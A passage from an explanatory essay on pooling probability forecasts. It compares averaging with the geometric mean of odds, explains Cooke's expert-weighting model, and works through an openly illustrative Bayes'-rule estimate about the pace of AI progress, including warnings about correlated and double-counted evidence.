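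The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 99, 1.5 and 0.43 to 1. Their product is about 63.6, and the cube root of that is 3.99. Odds of 3.99 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 80%.

The two methods nearly agree unless a forecast is close to 0% or 100%:

| Forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, 60%, 40% | 60% | 61% |
| 99%, 60%, 30% | 63% | 80% |
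| 99.99%, 60%, 30% | 63% | 95% |

When a forecaster moves from 99% to 99.99%, they now think failure is a hundred times less likely, but the average of the group's probabilities hardly changes. The geometric mean of the group's odds rises a lot, which helps if the forecaster has seen the test results but hurts if they are just overconfident.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each rule gives exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when each forecast assumes a different case and only one of the cases applies. For example, Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Someone might have given this a 95% chance if Amodei meant Anthropic's code and 2% if he meant everyone's. If both readings are equally likely, the chance is the average, 48.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 38%.

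Taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds averages the strength of their evidence. The result can be exactly right when forecasters are overconfident. Suppose two people start at even odds and each find independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but both exaggerate and say 16 to 1. Their combined evidence justifies odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of their forecasts.

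If forecasters have independent evidence and report it accurately, neither rule makes full use of it. Suppose two analysts both start at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each ends up at 50%, so both rules give 50%. But the correct odds are 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80%.

Combining forecasts with the wrong rule can be worse than ignoring them. In a simulation where averaging was correct, Tammet and colleagues found that multiplying the forecasters' odds did worse than always forecasting 50%.

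### Which rule is more accurate?

Most of the evidence from real forecasts favours working with odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the plain average, and extremising it (pushing the result further from 50%) improved accuracy again. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner, 2014) reports a 26.7% better Brier score than simple averaging, but its method also corrected the individual forecasts before combining them, so using odds explains only part of the improvement.

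The advantage may be small in practice. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 methods using up to three datasets. The plain average was among the worst and an extremised average among the best, but their Brier scores differed by a few hundredths at most. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also prefers averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and describes this preference as empirical rather than formal.

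Averaging has a practical advantage when there are more than two outcomes: the results add up to 100% without rescaling. Suppose one forecaster puts the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress at 80%, 10% and 10%, and another puts them at 10%, 10% and 80%. The averages are 45%, 10% and 45%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each outcome separately gives 40%, 10% and 40%, which add up to only 90% and need rescaling.

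Extremising is risky for forecasts about AI. It worked for Hanea and colleagues because the average forecast was on the right side of 50% at least 84% of the time. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave low probabilities to AI results that then happened, and extremising would have made those probabilities even lower.

The geometric mean without extremising is probably the better default for forecasters with similar access to the evidence. But if one gives 99% and another gives 30%, asking the confident one for reasons will usually help more than using a better formula.

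### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

Both rules can give some forecasters more weight than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to set such weights by testing the experts. They answer questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give a median, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

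If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figures, 45% between the low figures and the medians, 45% between the medians and the high figures, and 5% above the high figures. Here are the scores of two invented experts on ten questions:

| | Expected | Dana | Erik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values below the low figure | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low figure and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
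| Between the median and the high figure | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Above the high figure | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | | 96% | 4% |

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. To find it, the organiser calculates 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values in each range and p is the expected share, then converts the result into a probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

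Narrower ranges get a higher information score, because an expert who says a benchmark score will be between 0% and 100% is certain to be right but unhelpful. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Erik's narrow ranges double his information score, but Dana's calibration score is about 49 times his. The standard version also drops experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, which the organiser chooses to give the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

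### Do the weights beat equal ones?

Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of 33 studies. But that comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen believed that the advantage disappears on other questions, according to Cooke (2008).

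Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the performance weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The performance-weighted forecasts scored better in 42 of the 49 studies. They were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but their greater precision more than made up for it.

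Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the experts differed in skill or some had just been lucky. They randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Asking experts for ranges seems to help even when their answers are weighted equally. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result gave a figure close to 200.

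The weights still need to be chosen carefully. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated panels and tested them on new questions. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights, while the standard version with an optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights.

### The shortage of test questions about AI

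The classical model requires test questions that resemble the real one, and hardly any exist for long-range AI forecasts. An organiser could ask experts to predict the score of a model that a company has tested but not yet released, and learn who is good at predicting benchmarks. But experts can't be tested on how AI changes the economy in the 20 years after it can do most office work, because that hasn't happened yet. The short-run scores from the 2022 tournament gave no basis for favouring some long-run views over others.

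A single surprise can also often affect the answers to several AI test questions, as it did in that tournament. Calleo found a similar problem in three studies of political violence, terrorism and the oil market, where 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Hanea and colleagues add that reliable weights require many more test questions for yes-or-no events than for quantities.

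Researchers who estimate AI risks have used weaker checks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question the experts' reasoning. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) checks whether experts who are far from the group's consensus also give wider ranges. That can expose careless answers, but an expert who agrees with a mistaken group will still pass. For long-range questions, giving roughly equal weight to people who pass basic checks is probably the best anyone can do.

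### An estimate by Bayes' rule

An outsider can use likelihood ratios to combine benchmark trends and online posts, even though these don't come with probabilities to pool. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

Suppose the claim is that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic is now growing at least 1.5 times as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios, and another careful person could choose different ones.

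| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds after counting it | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 1 | 50% |
| Index trend | 6 | 6 | 86% |
| Inside evidence other than the index | 2 | 12 | 92% |
| Staff self-reports | 1.2 | 14.4 | 94% |
| Widespread posts saying AI has stalled | 0.8 | 11.5 | 92% |

Using Anthropic's index, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up. The chance of such a result might be 60% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, which gives a ratio of 6. The 10% allows for an unusually slow baseline and for changes in what the index measures.

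The other inside evidence gets a ratio of only 2 because METR considers much of it ambiguous and outsiders can't see most of it. Staff would probably report large gains from AI whether or not the claim was true, so their reports get 1.2. Some people would also almost certainly post that AI had stalled. If a wave of such posts had a 76% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 95% chance if it was false, the ratio is 0.8.

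### Two ways to get it badly wrong

The ratio of 0.8 applies to all the posts together. If someone instead treated 1,000 posts as independent and gave each a modest ratio of 0.9, the combined ratio would be 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, and the claim would look practically impossible. It would take 58 more pieces of evidence as strong as the index trend to bring the claim back to even odds. Treating 1,000 enthusiastic posts the same way, with a ratio of 1.1 each, would multiply the odds by about 10⁴¹.

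The effective number of opinions gives a rough correction. If the posts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 posts count as about two independent ones, and their combined ratio is 0.9², or 0.81. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about ten, the combined ratio is 0.35, and the claim's probability ends up at 84%.

Counting the same evidence twice is easier to miss. An outsider might give the index a ratio of 6 and then give METR's report another 6, even though the report's estimate of the speed-up comes from that index. The result would rise from 92% to 98.6% without any new evidence. The report's ratio should reflect only what it contains besides the index, which is why the table gives it a 2.

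### Which inputs matter

Changing one input at a time shows which ones the 92% depends on:

| Input | Values tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 20% to 80% | 74% to 98% |
| Index trend | 2 to 12 | 79% to 96% |
| Other inside evidence | 1 to 4 | 85% to 96% |
| Staff self-reports | 1 to 1.5 | 91% to 94% |
| Posts saying AI has stalled | 1 to 0.5 | 94% to 88% |

The starting probability and the index matter most. An outsider with an hour to spare would do better to check whether the index's baseline was unusually slow than to read more posts. Someone who chose the most sceptical value for every input would start and finish at 20%, because the ratios would cancel out.

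An outsider may be unsure whether the index is sound or so distorted that its ratio should be 1. The result is 92% if the index is sound and 66% if it is that distorted. Averaging is the right rule because these are alternative cases, and it gives 79% if both still seem equally likely after considering all the evidence.

The probability also depends on which models the claim covers. If it covers the best models from all companies, the public ECI is more relevant than Anthropic's index, and its speed-up of roughly 1.4 times is just below the threshold. With a ratio of 1 for the ECI and 1.5 for the inside evidence, which comes from only one company, the probability falls to 59%.

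### Different claims need different weights

Public testimony deserves much more weight on whether AI is reliable in ordinary use, such as whether office workers can trust their current AI assistants with routine tasks without checking the results. People who use these tools every day see the mistakes themselves, while the growth rate of an index is weak evidence of how often those mistakes happen.

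Suppose a random sample of office workers reports frequent errors in routine work. That result might have a 15% chance if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, a ratio of 0.3. These ratios are also invented:

| Evidence | Pace at least 1.5 times as fast | Reliable in ordinary use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index trend | 6 | 1.2 |
| Other inside evidence | 2 | 1 |
| Staff self-reports | 1.2 | 1.1 |
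| Public testimony | 0.8 (posts) | 0.3 (random survey) |
| Result from even odds | 92% | 28% |

The survey accounts for most of the difference. If the only public testimony were online posts with a ratio of 0.8, the result for reliability would be 51%. The 92% is about pace and the 28% is about level, so they don't conflict.

Whether faster progress is desirable depends partly on values, so likelihood ratios can help only with the forecasts involved.

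An engineer's preference counts no more than anyone else's on questions of values, and someone who posts a hundred times still counts as one person. Explaining the likely consequences to a random sample of people and then asking their opinion would be a much better guide than counting posts.
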